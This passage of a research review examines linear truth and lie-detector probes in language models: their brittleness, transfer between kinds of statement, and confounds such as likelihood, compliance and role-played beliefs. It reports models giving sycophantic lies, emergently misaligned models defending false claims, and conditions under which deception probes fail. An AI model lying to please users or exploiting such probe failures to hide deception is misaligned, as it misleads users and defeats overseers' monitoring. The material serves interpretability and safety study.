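Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, refitted their probes to each altered version of a dataset to find out whether true and false statements could still be separated at all. They added typos or stray punctuation, reordered the words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, machine-translated the statements into French and Spanish, or negated them. They fitted more than 2,000 probes across four datasets and ten models.

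They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity,

PPL(u) = exp{−(1/N) Σ log P(u_i | u_<i)}

where N is the number of tokens and P(u_i | u_<i) is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For OLMo, a model whose training data are public, Haller and colleagues confirmed that statements with high perplexity contain word sequences that are rare in those data.

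Probes for Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. Their AUROCs fell as the perplexity of the altered versions rose, as they did on the other datasets and for most of the other models. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model answered correctly as on the full set, so truth was harder to decode from unusual wordings even when the model apparently had the relevant knowledge.

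Negation was an exception. A non-linear probe fitted to negated statements did about as well as one fitted to the originals. The activations still contained the information, so the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found was in the trained classifier.

The other changes less clearly preserved the meaning. With enough typos in a city's name, no reader can tell whether the statement is true. Translation lowered the AUROC considerably without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar wording can't be the reason, but translation errors might be. Bürger and colleagues had a native speaker check their German statements, and their probe, fitted only to English, was just a few percentage points less accurate on these than on the English ones. The Yoda versions are better evidence of brittleness because they mostly rearrange the words, and their AUROC fell roughly in line with the rise in perplexity.

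A model may also have no basis for judging a statement. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad combined true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings with statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The names are invented, so a model is very unlikely to have learned anything about them. Across 16 open models, ordinary truth probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even though the procedure allowed the probes to abstain.

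Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore fitted three probes, each separating one class (true, false or neither) from the other two. Their method also scores every token instead of only the last, because "The city of Riga is in Latvia" doesn't become true or false until the word "Latvia". The combined classifier was more accurate than the ordinary probes and transferred better between the three topics.

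Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compared the direction for "true" with the direction for "false" using cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the directions point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The result was well above −1, so the researchers conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood as opposites.

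That doesn't follow, because the three-way design can produce the same result. Suppose true statements have the activation (1, 1), false ones (−1, 1) and invented ones (0, −1). The first entry encodes truth and falsehood as exact opposites, and the second encodes whether the names are familiar. With equal numbers in each class, the difference of means between true statements and all the others is (1.5, 1), and for false statements it is (−1.5, 1). The cosine between these directions is −0.38 rather than −1. The experiment is better evidence that activations contain something besides truth, possibly just whether the names are familiar.

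### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

A general truth direction should also work for statements that take more effort to check. Poulis and colleagues built their harder tasks from the same facts about cities, so that a failure wouldn't be due to the model not knowing the geography. The simplest statements place one city in a country. Others negate such a statement, join two with "and", or give a count, such as "Exactly 2 of these cities are in Italy: Rome, Oslo, Milan, Cairo, Lima". A separate set contains arithmetic with one, two or three operations.

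At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted to the simplest statements worked well on negations and on pairs joined by "and". It also worked on counts over two cities, which a model can check as two separate facts, but did much worse on counts over five. Fitting the probe to the harder two-city counts didn't help, as its AUROC on five-city counts was only 0.57. A probe fitted to the five-city counts themselves reached 0.82, so the activations did contain some information about which counts were right.

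Arithmetic probes also did worse as the sums got longer. A probe fitted to sums with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on sums with three. But a probe fitted to sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple, negated and paired statements about cities. Statements about sums and cities share little vocabulary, so this is some of the best evidence that different kinds of statement share a direction.

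Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. This raised the average AUROC of the one-operation probe on statements about cities to 1.0. For simple facts about cities, the direction fitted with the question was almost perpendicular to the one fitted without it, while directions fitted under differently worded questions were closely aligned. A probe fitted to statements alone can therefore fail when the prompt includes such a question, even if the statements are identical.

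The results for the hardest tasks are difficult to interpret because Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers. With the question in the prompt, even a probe fitted to sums with three operations had an AUROC of only 0.59 on other sums of that kind. A model of this size may not have computed the answer by the end of the statement, in which case there was no representation of the statement's truth for the probe to detect. The five-city counts are more informative, although the greater length of those statements may explain part of the drop.

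### Correct answers to different questions

Azizian and colleagues studied whether models' answers were correct, rather than whether given statements were true. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, used another language model to judge the answers, and fitted a probe to predict whether each answer was right. Most of their results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, at the token that ends the answer.

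Probes transferred well among three datasets of general knowledge, but mostly failed to transfer between these and questions about biology or mathematics. The cosine between two probes was usually below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues call such directions nearly orthogonal (perpendicular), which is a loose use of the term. The activations have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017. Two probes with a cosine of 0.3 would therefore be much more similar than chance predicts.

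Their experiments with mixtures are more persuasive. When they fitted a probe to six datasets and tested it on the seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe fitted to the seventh. No weighted sum of the six separate directions matched that probe, nor did a more complex classifier made of 16 small networks. This failure also makes probes less useful in practice. One method for limiting how often a probe labelled wrong answers as right on a new dataset kept the average rate to 9 per cent, but the probe then identified only 24 per cent of the right answers.

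*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) also reports small cosines between directions from different tasks. The team calculated each direction from fifty labelled examples of one kind of question, either school science, high-school biology or questions that invite common misconceptions. In two small models, every pair of directions had a cosine between −0.15 and 0.15, while in a third model the directions were partly aligned. The team uses the small cosines to explain why the science direction failed on the misconception questions. But they also report that the science direction transferred to related exam subjects, where using it to choose answers was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than using the model's own probabilities. A small cosine between two tasks' directions therefore doesn't reliably predict that one will fail on the other's task.

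### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, made the broadest comparison of this kind. They had another language model write true and false statements of four kinds and took a fifth kind from an existing dataset:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water at sea level
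- logical, such as "If a = b and b = c, then a = c"
- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- ethical, in which the model calls a described action wrong or not wrong

Each logistic regression probe was fitted to one of five kinds of statement, using Llama-3.3-70B's activations averaged over all tokens of its reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others. The kinds vary widely, including facts that depend on a story, such as those about Peter Pan, and facts that depend on a definition, such as those about triangles.

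Two other datasets gave very different results. Ying and colleagues collected sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to please the user. They first asked the model multiple-choice questions about science and technology, then repeated each question with a fictional biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. The model gave in 8.5 per cent of the time. They paired each lie with an honest reply to the same question and biography, but with the expert favouring the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell the lies from the honest replies just by detecting agreement.

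The other dataset puts Azaria and Mitchell's statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues label the true ones as lies. They call this expectation-inverted lying.

Probes fitted to the five kinds of truth had AUROCs of about 0.55 on these two datasets. Reversing the dishonest character's labels to match literal truth changes 0.55 to 0.45, so the probes didn't track literal truth there either. A probe fitted to the dishonest character's statements had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A probe fitted to labels that count false statements as correct should score below 0.5, but one that had simply learned truth with the sign reversed would have scored 0.

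The format of the replies, as well as the motive for lying, may contribute to the poor transfer to sycophancy. The sycophantic replies name a lettered option in a technical question, whereas most of the other datasets contain complete statements. Testing wrong answers to the same questions, without a user's opinion in the prompt, would help separate the effect of the format from that of sycophancy.

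Ying and colleagues then asked whether the geometry of the probes could predict which ones would transfer. Ordinary cosines did this badly. Most were near zero, even for pairs such as definitional and empirical truth, where the transfer AUROC was 0.99. They replaced the ordinary cosine with one weighted by the covariance Σ of the test data, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction:

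cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test data. Suppose activations have two entries and only the first varies. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But their scores always differ by the same amount, so they rank every item identically and their weighted cosine is 1. Real activations also vary mostly along relatively few directions. Those in the experiment have 8,192 entries but vary appreciably along fewer than 100 directions.

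The weighted cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. This is a good reason to distrust claims about separate truth directions that rely on ordinary cosines, including those of Azizian and colleagues and of Armstrong and colleagues, although it doesn't affect the transfer failures they measured. The close fit is not very surprising, because the probe fitted to the test domain already ranks that domain's items almost perfectly. Any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also do well. We also can't use the weighted cosine to predict transfer to a new kind of statement without labelled examples of that kind, because calculating it requires a probe fitted to them.

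Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models, which have learned only to predict text. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes fitted to the four kinds of truth other than ethical had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, it fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Chat training therefore seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. In two Qwen models, however, the difference appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large weights, so it depends partly on which direction the fitting procedure selects. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but it could instead be a side effect of the same training.

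### Does failed transfer rule out a general direction?

Many of these experiments invite the following argument:

1. A probe fitted to one kind of statement fails on another.
2. If the model had a direction that worked for both kinds, the probe would have found it.
3. So the model has no such direction.

The second premise is false. In the activations that Bürger and colleagues studied, a general truth direction, t_G, separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements. But a probe fitted to affirmative statements finds t_G + t_P, and the t_P part ranks negated statements the wrong way round, so the probe can fail on them.

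Ying and colleagues fitted a single probe to all their datasets together, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe, including on both kinds of lie. One direction therefore worked for all the datasets, although the separate probes had not found it.

They then looked for directions of different generality by erasure. If v is a direction of length 1, replacing each activation x with

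x′ = x − (vᵀx)v

removes everything that a probe could read along v. Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all the datasets, removed its direction, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another and all worked across the datasets. The first alone was between 85 and 100 per cent accurate on each of them. After removing the general directions, along with others that only some datasets shared, Ying and colleagues could still find directions that were accurate on one dataset and close to chance on the rest.

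In a second analysis, Ying and colleagues erased all the linear information about one kind of truth and fitted new probes to the altered activations. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own kind, but transferred to only some other kinds. They conclude that truth directions range from general to specific, and that many are shared by only some kinds of statement.

This conclusion reconciles much of the earlier evidence, but it is hard to refute, since nearly any pattern of transfer would fit some mixture of general and specific directions. It would be more informative if it predicted which kinds of statement share a direction. Some of the specific directions may also have little to do with truth, because a language model wrote most of the statements, and its false ones may differ from its true ones in style. Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false statements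 about cities after removing t_G and t_P, which they attributed to features that correlate with truth only within a topic.

Failed transfer still counts as evidence against a general direction when the fitting data are varied. Mixing many kinds of statement should weaken features peculiar to one, so a probe's failure on a seventh dataset after fitting to six is stronger evidence than its failure on a second after fitting to one. Ying and colleagues' combined probe doesn't contradict the six-dataset result, because it was fitted to examples from every dataset they tested it on. They cite 2024 work by Junteng Liu and colleagues in which probes fitted to more than 40 datasets transferred well to new tasks. Six datasets may have been too few, and correct answers may also vary more from task to task than true statements do.

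### Does a joint probe show a single concept of truth?

A joint probe can work for every kind of statement even when the kinds have nothing in common, so its success doesn't show that the model has one concept of truth.

Suppose a toy model stores the truth of statements about geography in the first entry of its activations, about arithmetic in the second, and about history in the third.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 1, 0) |
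|---|---|---|
| Geography, true | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Geography, false | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| Arithmetic, true | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Arithmetic, false | (0, −1, 0) | −1 |
| History, true | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| History, false | (0, 0, −1) | 0 |

A probe fitted to geography alone has the direction (1, 0, 0) and gives every arithmetical statement a score of 0. A probe fitted to both subjects has the direction (1, 1, 0) and separates true from false statements perfectly in each. But this direction is only the sum of two unrelated directions, and it does not separate true from false statements about history. Testing the probe on held-out statements about geography and arithmetic would not reveal this.

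In real models too, a general direction may be a combination of specific ones. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe fitted to all seven datasets did about as well as the plain sum of seven probes fitted to one dataset each. Ying and colleagues suggest that their own general directions may be combinations of this kind. This would fit their finding that steering along a general direction slightly worsened the model's factual answers, while steering along most of the specific ones slightly improved them.

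If a probe works on a kind of statement left out of its training, that is better evidence that the kinds have something in common. The transfer from sums to cities and the transfer among the five kinds of truth are therefore stronger evidence than the success of any probe trained on several kinds together. What the kinds have in common could still be something other than truth.

The labels used to fit Ying and colleagues' joint probe create a further problem. "Paris is in France" is labelled honest when the user has asked for a fact, but a lie when the user has asked the model to play a dishonest person. To do well on both, the probe must give the sentence a high score in the first case and a low score in the second, so it can't be measuring whether the statement is true. It may be measuring something closer to whether the reply is what the user expects, but that doesn't fit the sycophancy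 data, where the reply that agrees with the user is sometimes the lie.

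## Properties that probes mistake for truth

Ying and colleagues' joint probe did not measure truth alone because of its labels. A probe with ordinary labels can fail less visibly, by tracking a property that usually accompanies truth. Researchers have tested four such properties: how likely the text is, whether the model is complying with instructions, what the character it is playing believes, and what the preceding context asserts.

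### Four confounds

The likelihood of a statement is the probability that the model gives to its sequence of tokens. It correlates with truth because people write more true statements than false ones about most subjects and developers train chat models to answer truthfully. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a quiz in which a wrong answer earns a point and a right one earns nothing. After sixteen rounds in which the model mostly gives wrong answers, the user asks whether 11 is a prime number. The correct answer is "Yes", but the model now gives "No" a much higher probability.

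A reply is compliant if it does what the instructions require. Chat models learn to be both truthful and obedient, so in most conversations the true reply is also the compliant one. In another test, von Klinski and colleagues ask for 7 + 6 and require the reply to be a single whole number in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is true but breaks the rule, while "[11]" is false but follows it. Other items require round brackets, so a probe can't infer the label from the bracket's shape alone.

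By default, a chat model plays a helpful assistant, whose beliefs about simple matters are mostly true, but it can also play a character who is wrong about the facts. In a third test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, so the answer "42" is true but contradicts her belief. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, so neither "42" nor "13" disobeys an instruction.

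Finally, probes can mistake agreement with the preceding text for truth. Most documents are consistent and mostly accurate, so a statement that fits its context is usually true. But if a passage says that New York is in the southern hemisphere, "New York has its shortest day in June" fits the passage and is false. Agreement with context is harder to separate from truth than the other confounds are, because context sometimes determines whether a statement is true. For example, "The children are wet" is neither true nor false until context establishes which children the speaker means.

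### Fifteen characters with false beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether existing probes for truth, lies and deception flag falsehoods that a model produces in character. They wrote prompts for 15 "anti-factual" personas: five from the real world, such as a flat-earther; five from fiction, such as a Harry Potter wizard; and five from history, such as an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. Each persona had about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality. Three models answered all 1,486 questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, for 8,916 responses in total. A language model checked that every assistant answer was true and that every in-character answer clearly contradicted it, and the first author then reviewed the results by hand.

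The researchers count a reply as a lie if it contradicts the model's "default belief", which is what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it denies that the Earth is round, even if the character is sincere. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a falsehood misinforms the user in the same way whatever led the model to produce it.

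In the original data, all the true replies follow the assistant's prompt and all the false ones follow a persona's, so a probe that detected only the phrase "staunch flat-earther" would perfectly separate that persona's false replies from the assistant's true ones. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore added a control in which the true and false replies both follow the persona's prompt. For example, the conspiracy theorist's prompt precedes both the assistant's statement that the Moon landing was real and the theorist's claim that the government filmed it on a set.

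The table gives AUROCs for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, counting replies as true if they agree with the default belief. The persona figures are averages over all 15 personas. In the last three columns, truth and the confound are always opposed.

| Data used to fit the probe | Each reply under its own prompt | Both replies under the persona's prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
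|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Factual statements, plus answers that disobey instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

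The first four rows show probes from earlier research, and all four have respectable AUROCs when each reply has its own prompt. When both replies follow the persona's prompt, two of the four fall below 0.5, so they tend to rank the character's falsehoods above the true replies. One of these two, by Alan Cooney and colleagues, adds the question "Did you lie?" after a reply and scores the activations at the model's answer. Its AUROC was 0.328 when both replies followed the persona's prompt and 0.991 when both followed the ordinary assistant's prompt. Showing the model text that it wouldn't have written under the given prompt therefore can't by itself explain the drop.

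Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that likelihood and compliance explain part of the failure, because a true reply is both unlikely and disobedient when the prompt asks the model to play a flat-earther. The table only partly supports this, since the two earlier probes that held up best under the persona's prompt, at 0.885 and 0.901, had the lowest scores on the compliance test. The model may represent breaking a rule about brackets quite differently from stepping out of character. The same confound can also affect a probe in one model and not in another. The probe fitted to true and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 for compliance on Llama but 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B.

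### Fitting a probe to disobedient answers

The last row of the table shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Their data combine affirmative and negated statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols with questions that come with an instruction conflicting with the truth. For example, the model is instructed to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both answers, and "Yes" is labelled true even though it disobeys the instruction and the model gives it less than a 1 per cent chance against "No".

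Adding examples in which truth and compliance differ helps a probe separate the two. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for a true reply and −1 for a false one, and the second is 1 for a compliant reply and −1 for a disobedient one. In ordinary data, true replies are at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), so logistic regression finds the direction (1, 1), which weights truth and compliance equally. The added examples put true replies at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). The widest gap between true and false replies is then along (1, 0), so compliance no longer affects the score.

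Adding the conflicting answers raised the AUROC under the persona's prompt from 0.885 to 0.976 on Llama, from 0.668 to 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B, and from 0.215 to 0.988 on Gemma 4 31B. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that perfect scores on the three confound tests are unsurprising because they designed the data to separate truth from such confounds. The persona results are better evidence because the fitting data contained no personas.

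Where a probe reads the activations can matter more than the data it is fitted to. One probe was fitted to the same kind of plain statements, without the chat format or the conflicting answers. On Llama under the persona's prompt, its AUROC was only 0.607 when it read the last token of the statement. Reading the marker that ends the model's turn raised this to 0.898.

A probe can pass the three confound tests and still fail with the personas. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for the character's belief and 0.990 for compliance, but only 0.171 when both replies followed the persona's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounds probably remain. The follow-up question itself may cause the low score. A flat-earther who denies that the Earth is round hasn't lied, because he believes what he said. A model that stays in character should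 therefore answer "no". The test with Nora might not detect this problem, because it describes her belief without asking the model to speak as her.

The new probe performed worst on fictional characters. Under the wizard persona's prompt, its AUROC on Gemma 3 was 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models are trained on so much text about fictional worlds that facts about those worlds are entangled with facts about ours. The labels are also open to dispute. Ying and colleagues counted "Peter Pan can fly" as true, whereas von Klinski and colleagues count a wizard who says that a winged horse is a living animal as lying.

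### Darwin and the ether

Another way to test for the character's belief is to compare falsehoods the character would accept with falsehoods the character would reject. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) does this for 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin in 1882. For each persona, the researchers collected 120 "era-believed" statements, which the persona would have accepted, and 120 "era-false" statements on similar topics, which people of the time already knew were wrong. Darwin, for example, would have agreed that light waves travel through an invisible ether. Both kinds of statement are false, so a probe that measures truth should score both low whichever persona the model is playing.

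Sturgeon and colleagues brought out each persona with a prompt describing the character, with a series of biographical questions and answers that never named him, and by fine-tuning models on 300 answers in his voice. The most thorough method, Open Character Training, trains a model on a written account of the character's worldview and then on the model's own descriptions of itself in character. For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples from a narrow topic, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave maliciously well beyond that topic.

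The probe scores were rescaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. After fine-tuning on answers written in character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, but the scores of statements believed in the character's era rose by only 0.05. Open Character Training raised them by 0.12. In the emergently misaligned model, the scores of claims that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

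The models' behaviour broadly matched these scores. When a user objected that many experts disagree, the fine-tuned models defended era-believed statements 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for truths that the character would have accepted. Models with Open Character Training defended era-believed statements 62 per cent of the time, and the misaligned model defended its false claims 56 per cent of the time. But misaligned models also defended false statements on neutral subjects at high rates, so the test partly measures stubbornness.

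Role-play did have some effect on the probe. On Llama, prompting and fine-tuning both lowered the scores of era-believed statements less than those of era-false ones, for all 15 personas. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that this isn't because the truth probe just measures what the character would say. A separate probe distinguished era-believed from era-false statements with 95 per cent accuracy, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. A low cosine is weak evidence for their claim, as Ying and colleagues' results showed, but the average scores are more convincing. On the truth probe's original scale, era-believed statements averaged −1.10 and era-false ones −0.97, compared with 0.41 for statements that were true in the character's time and still are.

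Most of these scores come from statements in the user's message, where the character isn't speaking. Even a probe that followed the speaker's beliefs would have no reason to adopt Darwin's there, so it matters that the results changed little when the researchers put the statements in the model's own turn. They trained the probe on plain text. On Llama, it worked well in the chat format at layer 56 but performed at chance around layer 30, so their layer 30 results deserve less weight. They also acknowledge that the probe may track coherence or likelihood.

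### Premises that shouldn't matter

To measure the effect of context on a probe, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed a premise before a hypothesis and recorded how much the hypothesis's probability changed:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

Here p(h) is the probability that the probe gives to the hypothesis alone, and p(h; q⁺) is the probability it gives when the hypothesis follows a premise labeled correct in the text. In one example, the premise is that a picture shows four children playing in water, and the hypothesis is that the children are wet. The models were Llama 2 and OLMo, which are now old and small.

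The probes' outputs changed appropriately when a relevant premise was added. One logistic regression probe for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave hypotheses that followed from their premises an average probability of 0.51 alone and 0.90 after the premise. But when the text called the premise incorrect, the average was still 0.81. The model couldn't see the pictures that the sentences described, so this high average can't reflect independent information about them. The probe most likely responded more to the mention of things like children and water than to what the text asserted about them.

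Irrelevant premises had an effect as well. Schouten and colleagues replaced each premise with an unrelated one, q′, and calculated

error = |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |PE|

An error of 1 means that an unrelated sentence shifts the probability by as much as the relevant premise does. Probes fitted without premises often had errors close to 1, even when random characters replaced the premise. Fitting with premises reduced the errors, but the probe in the example about the children still had an error of 0.72 for unrelated sentences and 0.57 for random characters. The errors measure only the size of the shift, so they show that context changes the probability but not that it moves the probability towards what the context asserts.

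The premise's own score also affected the hypothesis. When Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of correct premises towards "false" along the probe's direction in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the probability of hypotheses that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points. In a separate comparison, OLMo's later layers showed a stronger tendency to treat premises as true after instruction tuning. A chat model may therefore be more susceptible to this confound than its base model.

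### Scores that reverse during a conversation

Long conversations can change scores much more. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted probes to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model each question with both possible answers and calculated

margin = Σ [score of the true answer − score of the false answer]

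A negative margin means that the false answers score higher overall.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short exchange in which the user announces "opposite day" and the model gives two wrong answers. After this exchange, a probe fitted to plain questions had a negative margin on basic science questions, meaning that it tended to score false answers above true ones. They thought the probe might be tracking which answer the model treated as appropriate, so they fitted a new probe to both plain questions and questions asked on opposite day, with all answers labeled by factual truth. This remedy is much the same as von Klinski and colleagues' use of conflicting answers.

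The new probe also reversed, but only on some subjects. The researchers replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model teaches the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margins for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in the same way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy on related questions fell from 78 per cent to zero, but it still answered 95 per cent of the general questions correctly.

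Repeating the discussion of consciousness with Gemma itself gave similar reversals, so they didn't depend on who had written the conversation. The smaller 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter one hardly changed. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and they note that asking a question may itself change the role the model plays.

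In the largest model, the role it played seemed to affect the scores more than the content did. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores rose and fell depending on which side Gemma was arguing. The scores moved much less when the user asked for a science-fiction story about a conscious language model, although the subject was the same. After the conversation about chakras, a final exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies reversed much, but not all, of the change in scores.

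A similar effect can occur in ordinary question answering. *Not One Belief* describes a probe that was fitted to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and not refitted after the user replied. The probe's score moved with whichever answer the model went on to keep.

### Truth according to the current speaker

A probe that gives high scores to a character's false beliefs has either failed by picking up compliance, likelihood or some other confound, or correctly detected a representation of what is true according to the speaker. Such a representation would help a model predict what a flat-earther says next.

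Most of the experiments can't distinguish these interpretations, because a character who speaks sincerely says what he believes and does what the prompt asks. If he is instructed to lie, he has to say something he doesn't believe to do what the prompt asks. The table shows which answer to "Is the Earth round or flat?" should score higher if a probe measures truth, truth according to the speaker, or compliance.

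| Prompt | Truth | Truth according to the speaker | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, answering honestly | round | round | round |
| Assistant, told to lie | round | round | flat |
| Flat-earther, answering honestly | round | flat | flat |
| Flat-earther, told to lie | round | flat | round |

The probe that Lampinen and colleagues fitted to plain questions reversed when the assistant had to give wrong answers, as the compliance column predicts. They fitted their second probe to both of the assistant's rows. That counts against both compliance and likelihood, since the wrong answer is also the likelier one on opposite day. But truth and truth according to the speaker agree in both rows, so the fitting data could not distinguish them. The second probe's later reversals are consistent with tracking truth according to the speaker, especially as they changed with each turn of an argument.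 If Gemma had learned something new about its own consciousness, the scores would not have swung back whenever it changed sides.

Von Klinski and colleagues also trained their probe on the assistant's rows alone, yet it still ranked true replies above false ones when the prompt described a flat-earther. Its AUROC was 0.900 even on Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Lampinen and colleagues found their reversals. So at least some directions in that model still separate true replies from false ones while it plays a character. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. A one-line prompt may create a weaker role than a long conversation. The probes read different tokens, and the questions about consciousness concern the model itself and have less certain answers than questions about the Moon landing. Applying both probes to the same conversations would show which of these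 differences matters.

A model may well represent both what is true and what a speaker believes. Schouten and colleagues cite work by Wentao Zhu and colleagues, who used short stories in which a character has a belief that may be mistaken. Linear probes could decode both what the character believed and what was true in the story. If the same holds when the model itself plays a role, a probe could fail to measure truth because it measures the speaker's beliefs instead.

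Training can also change what a model accepts when it isn't role-playing. *Social Priors* (2026) took a truth direction from the original Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to copies fine-tuned to accept different accounts of the world. The direction still separated ordinary true and false statements, with AUROCs of at least 0.94. Negating a claim from the account a copy had learned to accept lowered the claim's score, while negating a claim from an account it rejected raised the score. The scores therefore depended on the claims' meaning and not just their topic, but they followed what each copy had learned to accept.

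The fourth row of the table could provide the strongest evidence for the speaker interpretation. If a probe still scores "flat" higher when the flat-earther is told to say "round", it can't be tracking compliance and is unlikely to be tracking likelihood. Under this interpretation, the scores should also change for unmentioned claims that the character would accept, such as that a ship could sail off the edge of the world. If "round" scores higher as soon as the instruction changes, the probe has probably failed. Probe failure would also be the better explanation if a second probe, fitted to a wide range of characters and conversations, tracked the facts for characters and topics that were not in its training data.

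Even a probe that preferred "round" in all four rows might be measuring what the ordinary assistant believes rather than what is true. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so their data can't separate the two. Separating them would require questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong and a character gets right.

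## Whether models represent logical validity apart from plausibility

A truth probe could also pick up logical validity by mistake. Careful writers mostly argue from true premises, and a valid argument with true premises must have a true conclusion. But an argument's validity doesn't always match the truth of its conclusion, as the earlier arguments about mercury and cobalt show. Four syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) show all the combinations of validity and truth.

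| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All whales are mammals. All mammals have lungs. So all whales have lungs. | All whales are fish. All fish have gills. So all whales have gills. |
| Invalid | All whales are animals. All mammals are animals. So all whales are mammals. | All whales are animals. All fish are animals. So all whales are fish. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form. Someone who judged the arguments only by their conclusions would wrongly reject the one about gills and wrongly accept the one concluding that whales are mammals.

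### The content effect

People often make these mistakes. In 1983 Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people tended to accept invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions. When subject matter influences judgements of logical form in this way, psychologists call it the content effect. The best-known explanation is that a fast, intuitive process responds to the conclusion, and slower analysis doesn't always correct that response. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported similar errors in language models.

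Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect in ten open models. They used 1,280 syllogisms about related groups, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and counted a conclusion as plausible if it was true. Their measure is

CE = ½[(A_valid,true − A_valid,false) + (A_invalid,false − A_invalid,true)]

where A is the model's accuracy on each kind of argument. CE is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if it completely determines the model's answers. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B.

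| Argument | Conclusion | Answering at once | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | true | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid | false | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | true | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| Invalid | false | 98.0% | 100.0% |

These figures give a content effect of 0.348 for immediate answers and 0.095 after written reasoning. Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for immediate answers but never exceeded 0.147 after written reasoning.

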